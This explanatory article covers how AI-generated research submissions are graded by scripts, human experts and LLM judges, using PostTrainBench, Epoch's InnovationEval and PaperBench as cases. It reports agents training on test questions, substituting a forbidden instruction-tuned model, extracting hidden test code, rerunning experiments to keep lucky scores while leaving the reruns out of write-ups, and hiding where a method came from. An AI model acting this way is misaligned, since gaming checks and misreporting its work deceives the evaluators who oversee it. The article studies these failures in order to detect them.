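# Human Review and LLM Judges in Grading AI-Generated Research: Reliability and Cost

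## What a research submission contains and how it is graded

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can write and run code, read the results, search the web and work for hours without help. By 2026 such agents were submitting whole research projects, consisting of a paper, the code behind it, trained models and logs. Grading a submission means deciding whether the claimed result is real, whether the agent obtained it within the rules of the task, and whether the method supports the conclusion. Frontier language models, the most capable ones available, do much of this grading because it takes experts so long. Human experts do the rest, and evaluators often check the models' grades against the experts' verdicts.

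### The task and what comes back

A typical task is to improve the training of a language model within a fixed amount of computing time. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. The agent receives a small base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. It has ten hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, to train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark. It may use any data, any training method and the open internet. The rules forbid training on the benchmark's own test questions or answers, altering the scoring script, and starting from any model other than the one supplied. The last rule matters because the developers of these small models also publish versions already trained to follow instructions, which score far higher and which an agent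 could simply download.

What comes back at the end is a research submission. In full it contains:

- a write-up, usually in the form of a scientific paper, with the scores the agent claims;
- the code that prepared the data, ran the training and produced the figures;
- one or more checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights that a grader can test again;
- logs and data from the experiments.

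Everything on that list except the write-up is called an artifact. There is also the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs while it worked, but not every grader can see it.

Evaluators differ in how much of this they require. Rank and colleagues scored the checkpoint and inspected the code. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and defined a submission as the paper, the code and the execution logs. Their task descriptions also required supporting records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs, or a separate training log for each random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run). Of the 135 submissions, 128 did not meet the requirements for files or records. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (*PaperBench*, 2025) had agents replicate published machine-learning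 papers and required a single script that regenerates every result. The evaluators ran that script on a clean machine so they could tell fresh output from numbers the agent had typed in beforehand.

### Why the final score is not enough

For the training task, a short program can load the checkpoint, run it on the test questions and print a score. This is a deterministic check, a scripted test that gives the same answer every time. The score may well be correct, but a grader can't tell from it how the weights came to produce that result.

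When Rank and colleagues audited their runs, they found 23 cases of contamination, meaning test material in the training data, across five agents. One agent, MiniMax M2.5, loaded all 448 questions of a graduate-level science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, copied test problems and added a suffix to the function names but left the logic and test cases unchanged. A scoring script can't distinguish the resulting checkpoints from those trained without test material. Rank and colleagues therefore gave every flagged run the untrained model's score, so their leaderboard depends on which runs were flagged as well as on what the script measured.

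Luck can also inflate a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that reran near-identical training runs, which can make random variation look like progress.

The same difficulty affects evaluations of a model's general ability. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the longest software task, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It found that the answer depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. Research & Development World reports that the estimate was 71 hours when METR discarded those runs, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures robust.

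### Three kinds of defect

A scope violation is a result obtained by means that the task's rules exclude, either explicitly or by clear intent. In the study by Rank and colleagues, the agent Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its base model, then submitted the publicly available instruction-tuned version instead.

A methodological flaw is a fault in design, analysis or comparison that leaves a claim unsupported even if the agent broke no rule. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents rejected their hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, some hand-picked and some synthetic, and presented the negative results as substantive findings. No rule prohibited small datasets, but these were too weak to show that the hypotheses were false.

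The remaining kind is a write-up that misstates what the agent did. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the submissions that Lee and colleagues collected, in which a paper reports 0.1000 as the result for one of its models. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting, and the human annotators found no entry that gave it as that result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were likewise in the agent's files, but attached to a different experiment, metric or run. Most unsupported numbers were therefore misattributed rather than fabricated, so a simple search for them will not expose the error.

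A submission can contain a scope violation and still report it honestly. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the agents that Rank and colleagues tested, relabelled its trained model's configuration so that the scoring script would apply a different text format from the one the evaluators had fixed. It then disclosed the change in its final message.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists 45 failure patterns, arranged partly by the stage of research at which they appear. The coarser division into scope violations, misstatements, and methodological flaws is more useful for grading because each kind requires different evidence. To find a scope violation, a grader needs the rules and a record of where the data and weights came from. To find a misstatement, a grader compares the write-up with the logs. Both checks can miss a methodological flaw, and finding one takes some knowledge of what a convincing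 experiment would have looked like.

### The graders and what they see

Scripts work on files and can rescore a checkpoint, compare two sets of weights or rerun the agent's code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a script that traces numbers in a paper to the agent's result files. It certifies a number only if the surrounding words match those around the entry in the file, and if slightly altered decoy values match less well.

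An LLM judge is a language model that receives a submission and grading instructions and returns a verdict or a score, but the material it receives varies a great deal. The judge that Rank and colleagues used was an agent with access to the code from the run and a list of permitted and forbidden practices. It answered two questions, one about test data and one about forbidden models, with a single line each. Starace and colleagues gave their judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Their criteria were weighted and arranged as a tree, and the judge graded them one at a time. Because a whole submission was often too long to process at once, the judge first ranked the files by relevance and then read only the top ten. The files available also depended on the criterion. The judge received the source code but no output when grading whether the code was correct, and the output but no source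 code when grading whether the results matched.

Some automated reviewers see only the paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares one such reviewer with reviewers that also had the artifacts and with human inspection, and concludes that the paper-only score cannot be trusted on its own. This is to be expected, because a misattributed number looks the same in the paper as a correct one.

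Human experts may see just as little, since a conference reviewer normally works from the paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, does not require reviewers to verify every line. Other evaluators ask for much more. In *FARS* (2026), a study of an automated research system, human reviewers checked each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw outputs. The most common problem was flawed experimental design, at 22.7% across 282 reviews. Reviewing in this depth is slow, and Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade attempts at a single paper.

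Evaluators can also use the graders in sequence. Passing a submission from an automated grader to a human reviewer is called escalation. Starace and colleagues used a program to search the agents' logs for forbidden websites, such as the original authors' code repositories, and sent the matches to a person. They disqualified ten of 646 runs.

### Measuring a grader

In a hypothetical batch of 100 submissions, 40 are defective and a grader flags 36.

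| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Three ratios describe the grader's performance:

- Recall is the share of defective submissions that the grader catches: 30 / 40 = 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound submissions that it wrongly flags: 6 / 60 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct: 30 / 36 = 83%.

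Some studies combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it comes to 0.79.

A grader's precision depends on how common defects are, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. If only 40 of 1,000 submissions are defective, a grader with 75% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 30 of them but also flags 96 sound submissions, so its precision is 24%. Precision measured on a batch full of bad work is therefore a poor guide to precision on a batch of mostly good work.

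Plain agreement is easy to misread for a related reason. The judge that Lee and colleagues used failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. A second grader that failed everything unread would agree with it 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the formula, pₒ is the observed share of cases on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the table, the grader and the true labels agree on 30 + 54 cases, so pₒ = 0.84. By chance they would agree on "defective" in 0.36 × 0.40 of cases and on "sound" in 0.64 × 0.60, so pₑ = 0.528 and κ = 0.66. The grader that fails every submission without reading it has a kappa of 0.

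The meaning of a published precision or recall figure depends on the unit of counting and on which outcome counts as positive. If a submission has four defects and a judge finds one, recall is 100% by submission and 25% by defect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat a traceable number as the positive outcome, so their script's precision of 92% (78 of 85) is the share of its approvals that were correct. They warn against reading a lack of approval as an accusation, because annotators could trace most of the numbers the script did not approve.

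### Where the correct answers come from

All of these measures require knowing which submissions are defective. Evaluators call this knowledge ground truth, or gold labels, and in this field it usually means the judgement of an expert who examined the work. But experts disagree. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

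Human annotators also make mistakes. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, one annotator gave four labels that contradicted the written labelling rules, and revised them only after a consistency review, done with an AI assistant, found them. The two annotators still agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 on 48 claims, but they were judging only whether a given number came from a given result. There is much more room to disagree about whether an experiment supports a conclusion. Some questions also can't be answered from the files. If a number has no source there, the agent may have invented it, or may have computed it and never saved it.

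When the expert overlooks a real flaw, the resulting label error distorts the table. The table records a false alarm if the judge flags the flaw and a correct pass if the judge overlooks it too.

Some published defect rates come from an LLM judge instead of an expert, and these depend on which model is used. The 114 integrity failures all come from the verdicts of one model, GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and rubric but different surrounding software, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had.

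Planting errors is one way to test error detection without relying on expert opinion. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted five known errors into each of 23 structured research packages that had already passed a basic check. The list of inserted errors serves as the answer key, so the test needs no human labelling. However, recall on such a test covers only the errors the researchers thought to plant, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

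## One evaluation in detail: Epoch AI's InnovationEval

If evaluators give agents a problem that human researchers have already solved, they can compare the agents' results with the human result instead of asking experts to rate every one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built InnovationEval on this idea, and Owen and Bye reported early results in October 2026. Both agents in the main comparison inflated their results, so Epoch's researchers still had to check each one before they could say how much of the human gain an agent had matched.

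### The task and the human result

Epoch gave two agents, one running Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new post-training technique that would score better than a strong existing baseline. Post-training is any further training of a language model after it has learned from a large body of general text, and a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The agents had no internet access and had to carry out the whole project, including the ideas, code, experiments and analysis, until they succeeded or gave up.

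The human result was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In SDPO, a model attempts a question and receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from another of its attempts. It then recalculates how likely it would have been to choose each word of the original attempt if it had seen that feedback. Training shifts the model towards the choices it would have made with the feedback, so it learns which words were wrong, not only that the attempt failed.

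Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the SDPO paper. The technique only had to be new to the model, so an agent that reinvented SDPO would have succeeded. Owen and Bye express results as a share of SDPO's gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

An agent that only equals the baseline gets 0%, and one that equals SDPO gets 100%.

Hübotter and colleagues published a comparison of SDPO with an improved version of GRPO, a standard method that gives each whole attempt a single score. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. On 131 programming-contest problems, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. A method with 15% of SDPO's gain would therefore beat GRPO by about half a point on the science and tool-use tasks, or by a little over one point on the programming problems. InnovationEval's percentages may not translate into exactly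 these amounts, but chance alone can produce differences of this size.

### From 35% to 15%

Of the two, only GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the baseline, and its improvement was small. On a generous assessment, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope.

The adjustment for time was necessary because Sol's method made training significantly slower, so comparing methods after equal numbers of training steps would give it more computing time. Suppose a baseline completes 300 steps in five hours and a slower method completes 200. A fair comparison at five hours uses the baseline's score at step 300 and the slower method's score at step 200.

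The training time at which two methods are compared can reverse their ranking. When Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on biology questions, SDPO scored 50.6% to GRPO's 35.1% after one hour, but 56.8% to GRPO's 59.9% after five hours.

To correct for time, a grader needs a training log that gives the time of each step, and scores or checkpoints from partway through the run. The final checkpoint isn't enough, because it includes the effect of the extra hours.

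The correction for scope removes improvements that came from repeating runs. To apply it, a grader needs a record of every run, including those the agent left out of its write-up, and the code or configuration files that show how little the runs differed. The transcript helps show why the agent launched the runs.

Owen and Bye think Sol achieved its improvement by copying earlier methods it had access to, so even the 15% is not evidence of a discovery. A benchmark score can't reveal copying, since a borrowed technique raises accuracy as much as an original one. A grader has to compare the code with existing work and check the transcript for signs of where the idea came from.

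### Repeated runs and what the agents reported

Two training runs of the same method rarely end with the same score, because chance affects both the training and the model's test answers. When they struggled to make progress, both agents exploited this by repeating near-identical runs and keeping the best result. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, but the agent claimed it did.

The transcripts show that both agents recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the metrics. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

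Owen and Bye consider this likely to be reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in ways that defeat the purpose of the measurement. They leave open how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A grader has to remove the gain from luck from the score in any case, but the cause matters more when deciding how far to trust the rest of the submission. An agent that didn't understand selection effects may still have reported its other experiments faithfully, but Fable 5's own description of its purpose makes it hard to believe that the reruns were innocent.

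GPT-5.6 Sol had also broken rules elsewhere. METR (2026) detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one software task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Such acts are fairly easy to recognise once a grader sees the commands, because an honest solution doesn't require them. But starting another training run is an ordinary part of research, and is misleading only when the agent keeps the luckiest result and doesn't report the others.

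Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue"; the problem was what the agents left out. A grader who rescored the best checkpoint or traced its number to a log file could well confirm the reported result without learning that the agent had picked the run for its score.

### What keeping the best run is worth

Probability theory gives the size of the effect. Suppose an agent trains the same method n times and reports only the highest score. Suppose also that the runs are independent and their scores are normally distributed with true mean μ and standard deviation s.

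For two runs with scores X₁ and X₂, the higher score can be written as the average of the two plus half the distance between them:

max(X₁, X₂) = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + |X₁ − X₂|/2

The average has an expected value of μ. The difference X₁ − X₂ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s√2, so its expected absolute value is √(2/π) times that standard deviation, or 2s/√π. Half of |X₁ − X₂| therefore has an expected value of s/√π, or about 0.56s. The agent gains just over half a standard deviation on average by keeping the higher-scoring of two equally good runs.

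For any number of runs, the expected best score is μ + cₙs, where

cₙ = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expression inside the integral multiplies each possible value z by the density for one run landing at z and the other n − 1 runs landing lower. The factor n appears because any of the runs could be the best.

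The table converts the result into points. Hübotter and colleagues report a standard error of 0.7 points over three runs for a version of SDPO that scored 48.8% on the programming problems. The standard error is s/√3, where s is the standard deviation between runs, so s is roughly 1.2 points. The last column applies when the agent compares its best run with a single run of an equally good baseline.

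| Runs | Expected gain from keeping the best | In points, if s = 1.2 | As a share of SDPO's 7.6-point gain | Chance of beating one baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.7 | 9% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 1.4 | 18% | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 1.8 | 24% | 91% |

The chances in the last column equal n/(n + 1). If the method and the baseline are equally good, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the best, and all but one use the method.

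With five runs, a worthless method would on average appear to achieve 18% of SDPO's gain on these problems, slightly more than the 15% that Owen and Bye credited to Sol after their corrections. This doesn't show that Sol's 15% was luck, because the noise estimate comes from a different experiment and rests on only three runs. But a few reruns can produce an apparent gain of that size, so an evaluator measuring a gain this small has to account for them.

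The first few reruns also add the most inflation. Going from one run to five adds 1.16s, while going from five to ten adds only 0.38s. Since 100 runs would add only about 2.5s, five runs produce nearly half as much inflation as 100. A grader who looks only for searches with hundreds of runs could therefore miss a short series that still distorts the result.

InnovationEval's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would also allow an agent a long series of runs. Each run in the science and tool-use experiments of Hübotter and colleagues took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. If a run in InnovationEval used the same amount, the agent could do 125 of them. If those runs differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

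### Taking the luck out

A grader can remove the bias without any new computation by replacing the highest score with the average over all the near-identical runs, because repeating a run doesn't raise the expected average. This works only if the logs include the failed and mediocre runs, which an agent has little reason to keep if it is repeating runs to get a high score.

Otherwise the evaluator needs new measurements, and it matters whether these are new tests of the same checkpoint or new training runs. Part of the variation in scores comes from training, because one run may really produce a slightly better model than another. The rest comes from testing, because a model may happen to suit the particular questions or may sample good answers on the day. If the two parts are independent and normal, with standard deviations a for training and e for testing, then s² = a² + e². A fresh test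 of the chosen checkpoint reduces the expected gain from selection

from cₙs to cₙa²/s

Retesting the same model removes the luck in testing but not in training, because the grader is still testing the luckiest model. New training runs with fresh random seeds remove both kinds of luck.

Suppose that s is 1.2 points, that training and testing contribute equally to the variance, and that the agent keeps the best of ten runs of a worthless method. On average, it will report a gain of 1.8 points. If the evaluator tests the same checkpoint again, the expected gain is about 0.9 points. If the evaluator retrains the method from scratch with new seeds and scores every run, the expected gain is zero.

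The fresh test needs new questions. If the evaluator reuses the old ones and makes the model give its most probable answer each time, the score will hardly change, and the agreement will mistakenly look like confirmation. Sampling new answers to the old questions removes the luck of sampling, but not the advantage of a checkpoint that happened to suit those questions.

The number of new runs needed depends on how large a gain the evaluator wants to confirm. With m runs each of the method and the baseline, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s√(2/m). At s = 1.2, three runs of each give a standard error of about 1.0 point, which is easily small enough to confirm SDPO's 7.6-point gain. A gain 15% as large would be 1.1 points, and would need about nine runs of each to reach twice its standard error. At 24 GPU-hours per run, those 18 runs would use 432 GPU-hours, about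 a seventh of the agent's allotment.

Repetition is much easier when training is quick. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes an evaluation in which models had to speed up the training of an image classifier, and each solution was scored by running it 200 times. An average over 200 runs has a standard error of only 0.07s. Repetition was valuable because many of the changes were slight. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained mostly by shortening a training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, and with few measurements it would be hard to tell whether such a small cut had reduced accuracy.

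### How this differs from ordinary tuning

One could object that human researchers also select their best results. Hübotter and colleagues report the highest score each method reached within one hour and within five hours of training. They also chose their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by accuracy at five hours, and both choices favour lucky measurements.

They made the same choices for the baselines, however, so selection raised both sets of scores and much of its effect should cancel out. The gain on the programming problems was also about six times the standard deviation estimated above, which no feasible number of reruns would produce by chance.

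Tuning also has a legitimate purpose, because a different learning rate may make the method better on average, and a fresh run can confirm that it did. Repeating a run without meaningful changes can't improve the average. In practice the boundary is less clear, because an agent can change a setting that has no effect and present the rerun as an experiment. New training runs with fresh seeds handle both cases without requiring the evaluator to decide what the agent intended, since only gains from settings that mattered will persist.

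### Mechanisms that did little

Both agents oversold the novelty of their work. In their write-ups, they gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged earlier methods, even where their reasoning showed that they had started from those methods.

Researchers usually test whether an advertised mechanism produced a score by running an ablation, in which they remove or change one component, keep everything else the same and train again. For example, SDPO differs from GRPO both in the feedback it uses and in how finely it assigns credit or blame within an attempt. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues trained a version that used the feedback but averaged the corrections, so that each attempt received a single value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, and versions with finer corrections did better still, which supports the explanation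 that both the feedback and the finer credit assignment help.

An agent's submission may contain the code for such an experiment but no results from it. The grader has to run the ablation, or at least notice that it is missing. The luck described above also affects ablations. If an agent compares the best of ten runs with its mechanism against one run without it, the mechanism will usually seem to help.

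### Later runs by models that probably knew the paper

While Epoch was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorised its details, so their runs tested whether an agent with some knowledge of the technique could make it work, rather than whether an agent could invent it.

GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of any agent, with a method it had derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO or say that the method came from existing work, so a grader who read only the write-up could have concluded that the agent had invented the method independently. But the agent had searched the starting code for "SDPO" during the implementation, and Owen and Bye concluded that memorisation accounted for most of its score. The search was part of the evidence that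 the method was not independently invented, and a grader would have needed the record of the agent's commands to see it.

Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score. Epoch also reran Fable 5 with the paper's text supplied. None of these runs matched the original SDPO result, so Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas, and not only having them, remains a bottleneck.

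The SDPO paper suggests one reason why knowing the idea may not be enough. The copy of the model that supplies the corrections has to change slowly or stay fixed during training. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely along with the model, the best score on the programming problems was 36.1%, below GRPO's 41.2%, and training eventually broke down. SDPO also did worse than GRPO on one of the smallest models they tried. An agent that implements the central equation correctly but lets the copy change too quickly could easily get a negative result and abandon a method that works. Finding out whether this happened to Fable 5.1 would require checking its logs, but a few failed experiments are weak evidence against SDPO.

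### How far one task can take the conclusion

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research and development. InnovationEval supports this only in part, because it consists of one task, with two agents in the main comparison and a few later runs. If an agent could match SDPO in half of its attempts, two independent attempts would still both fail a quarter of the time. The result of a single project also depends heavily on which idea the agent happens to pursue early. Owen and Bye describe the results as early and plan to expand and repeat the test. They also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

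The comparison with a human paper is somewhat unfair to the agents too. SDPO is a published success, and the comparison omits human projects that produced nothing comparable, so each agent's own project is in effect measured against the best of many human attempts. The agents also worked without access to new literature, which human researchers read all the time. A fairer test of relative ability would give several human teams the same problem, budget and restrictions, though it would cost far more.

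The evidence about misleading reports is more consistent. All four models gave a misleading account of what was new or what had worked. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both exploited reruns and oversold their methods, GPT-6 Astra concealed the source of its method, and Fable 5.1 credited a change that did little. However, all four faced the same task, and METR believes that an evaluator's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. Different instructions, such as a requirement to list every run, might have produced more candid reports.

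Owen and Bye argue that such behaviour makes AI less valuable for research, because a person has to check everything carefully. How much value is lost depends on how much effort the checking takes. The reruns in InnovationEval would have been easy to discount if the agents had handed in a complete list of runs with their scores, and the memorisation in Astra's case was visible in a single search command. Judging whether a method was really new took more expertise, which would have been needed even with a complete record.

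The test also goes out of date quickly. Hübotter and colleagues released their paper in January 2026, and by October Epoch was testing models that seemed to have memorised it. To measure invention in newer models, evaluators will need a human result published after those models' training cutoff, and will have to check again that the agent doesn't already know it.

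## How an LLM judge grades a research submission

Epoch's researchers had only a handful of projects to check, while Starace and colleagues had 646 runs and Lee and colleagues had 135 papers in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. Both of these larger benchmarks used an LLM judge. Software first selects files from the submission and converts them to text that fits the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The judge then applies the rubric item by item, giving a verdict and reasons for each, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. Each step can lose information that later steps can't recover.

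### The rubric

PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, set the pattern for many later judges. It asks agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference. Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree whose root requires the agent to have reproduced the paper's core contributions. The branches divide this into experiments and parts of experiments, and each leaf is a single requirement to pass or fail. Starace and colleagues kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check a leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, with 69 in the smallest tree and 1,963 in the largest.

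The judge grades three types of leaf. For a Code Development leaf, it checks whether the code correctly implements some part of the method. For an Execution leaf, it checks whether that part ran when the evaluators started the agent's script on a clean machine, and for a Result Match leaf, whether the outcome agrees with the paper. The goal is to match the results, but agents rarely get that far, so the other two types give credit for partial progress.

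### Choosing the files

The PaperBench judge keeps source code, documentation and configuration files for leaves about code and execution. For leaves about results, it keeps documentation and plain-text files likely to hold tables, so a result that exists only as an image of a plot doesn't count. The tables count only if they changed after the evaluators started the script.

The judge grades results without the source code, so it can't tell whether a program computed a matching number or simply printed it. The clean run doesn't help, because a program that prints a fixed number will print it on any machine. The judge could catch this only when grading a separate leaf about the code.

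The material a judge is given can matter more than the choice of judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges of very different prices check the same texts with and without the source material. On one collection of claims, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of defective items flagged and the share of sound items passed) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance. With the source, it was between 0.775 and 0.795, so even the worst judge with the source did much better than the best judge without it. In another test, supplying a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. The texts were mostly summaries and answers to questions, which are much simpler than a research project. But a submission often contains logs from abandoned runs, which could easily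 mislead a judge in the same way.

### Fitting the context window

The PaperBench judge reads all the selected files if they fit in its context window with 10,000 tokens to spare (a token is a word or part of one). Otherwise it chooses the files that look most relevant from their names and locations alone, so it can miss a decisive line in a file with an uninformative name.

A judge may not need to read everything. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of the full source's recall, while burying the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by two to five points. A good selection therefore loses little recall and may even improve it. However, selection works best for an error that contradicts a particular passage. If a rubric item prohibits training on test data, a judge can confirm a violation from one file but needs all the relevant files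 to rule one out.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on single rubric items, applied to either research reports averaging 7,100 tokens or coding-agent transcripts averaging 49,400. All but one model did worse on the transcripts. Length is probably part of the reason, although the rubric items for the two sets also covered different things.

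### Whether the evidence reached the judge

After the right files are selected, a program called a renderer still has to convert them into text for the judge. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, describe a renderer that dropped the most important part of the transcripts. They use the term "input assurance" for evidence that a judge's input meets the evaluation's requirements.

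Each step in an agent's transcript can have a message and a separate field for tool calls, which are the commands the agent issues. The renderer copied the messages and the results of the commands but left out the commands. Agents often leave the message empty when they issue a command, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged appeared blank. The pipeline also compared hashes, which are short values computed from a file's contents, and they all matched. The matches showed only that the files hadn't changed since the hashes were recorded, and the files had lacked the commands from the start.

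Xia and colleagues tested whether a judge flags more errors when it can read what happened after a step. They took one wrong step and one correct step from each of 30 transcripts. The judge graded every step twice with the transcript cut off at that point and twice with the full transcript, and a flag counted only if both attempts agreed. The table gives the number of steps, out of 30, that Claude Opus 5 flagged.

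| | Wrong steps, cut transcript | Wrong steps, full transcript | Correct steps, cut transcript | Correct steps, full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands missing | 2 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Commands restored | 20 | 22 | 2 | 2 |

The effect of later context was measured as the extra flags on wrong steps minus the extra flags on correct steps. With the commands missing, this gives (17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13. With the commands restored, it gives (22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2. Most of the apparent benefit of later context came from the missing commands, which left the judge nothing to grade in the cut transcripts.

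The verdicts did not make clear to the evaluators that commands were missing from the cut transcripts. For all 26 wrong steps that were blank, Opus 5 declined to decide, which counted as no error. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 of the 27 correct steps that were blank. The models had different prompts and settings, which may partly explain the difference.

A judge can reach a correct verdict without having the relevant evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test in which judges received only evidence written for other claims. A small model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims. Across the arrangements tested, between 63% and 81% of these definite verdicts were correct.

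Xia and colleagues propose four obligations for the software that prepares a judge's input, each with a test:

- Required content must survive rendering. The test is to render a step whose action appears only in the command field, and compare the text with the original record.
- Automated checkers must cover every requirement. The test is to break each requirement deliberately. Two separately written checkers both accepted a result with no matching command, because they checked only that every command had a result.
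- A failed check must stop the process. In one test, the program that built the input reported an error, but the later steps continued and delivered the faulty text.
- The judge must read exactly what the software last checked. The test is to change a file after the check and see whether the system refuses it.

With three added controls, the pipeline stopped 18 of 19 constructed faults before any text reached a stand-in for the judge, and the remaining fault was harmless. The study covers only one pipeline, which its authors chose because they had already found the omission there, and they knew the code when they wrote the faults. The transcripts came from customer service and similar tasks, but research graders depend on the same kind of record. In Epoch's study, the search for "SDPO" helped reveal the source of GPT-6 Astra's method. That search was a command, so this renderer would have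 deleted it.

### Applying the rubric item by item

For each leaf, the PaperBench judge receives the original paper, clarifications from its authors, nearby rubric items for context, the leaf's requirement and the selected files. Grading the leaves separately keeps each question small, but the judge may then miss a contradiction between two experiments if no leaf covers it.

Evaluators can save effort by asking the judge about several items at once, but Peng and colleagues found that this reduces accuracy. Starace and colleagues tried a similar method, merging everything below a certain level of the tree and having the judge score each merged branch from 0 to 1. On one submission, merging below the third level gave nearly the same overall score as grading every leaf. They also saw cases where the method worked poorly, and they regard it as experimental.

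Some rubric items can't be graded because they are ambiguous or unverifiable. Peng and colleagues discarded about 6% of the items in existing rubrics for this reason, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. If an evaluator leaves such items in, the judge will usually return a verdict anyway, and it will count as much as any other.

A rubric also can't capture everything an expert would object to. Lee and colleagues had scientists read three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had written them. Lee's team then checked whether the rubrics covered each of the scientists' criticisms and, if so, whether the judge had agreed.

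| Subject of the criticism | Number | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper pursued its direction successfully | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The rubrics worked best on the question they were designed to answer. But these figures treat the scientists' criticisms as the correct answers, so a judge that marked nearly every item as failed would also score well. The figures are better evidence that the judge detects real weaknesses than that it passes sound work.

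### The verdict and its reasons

The PaperBench judge first states what it expects from a correct submission, based on the paper, and must explain its verdict. A second model then reduces the answer to a 0 or 1 and a short explanation. The score does not record any doubt the judge expressed, so a borderline pass counts the same as an obvious one.

Asking an LLM judge for evidence can improve its verdict. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite them for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A human reviewer can also start by checking the cited sentences.

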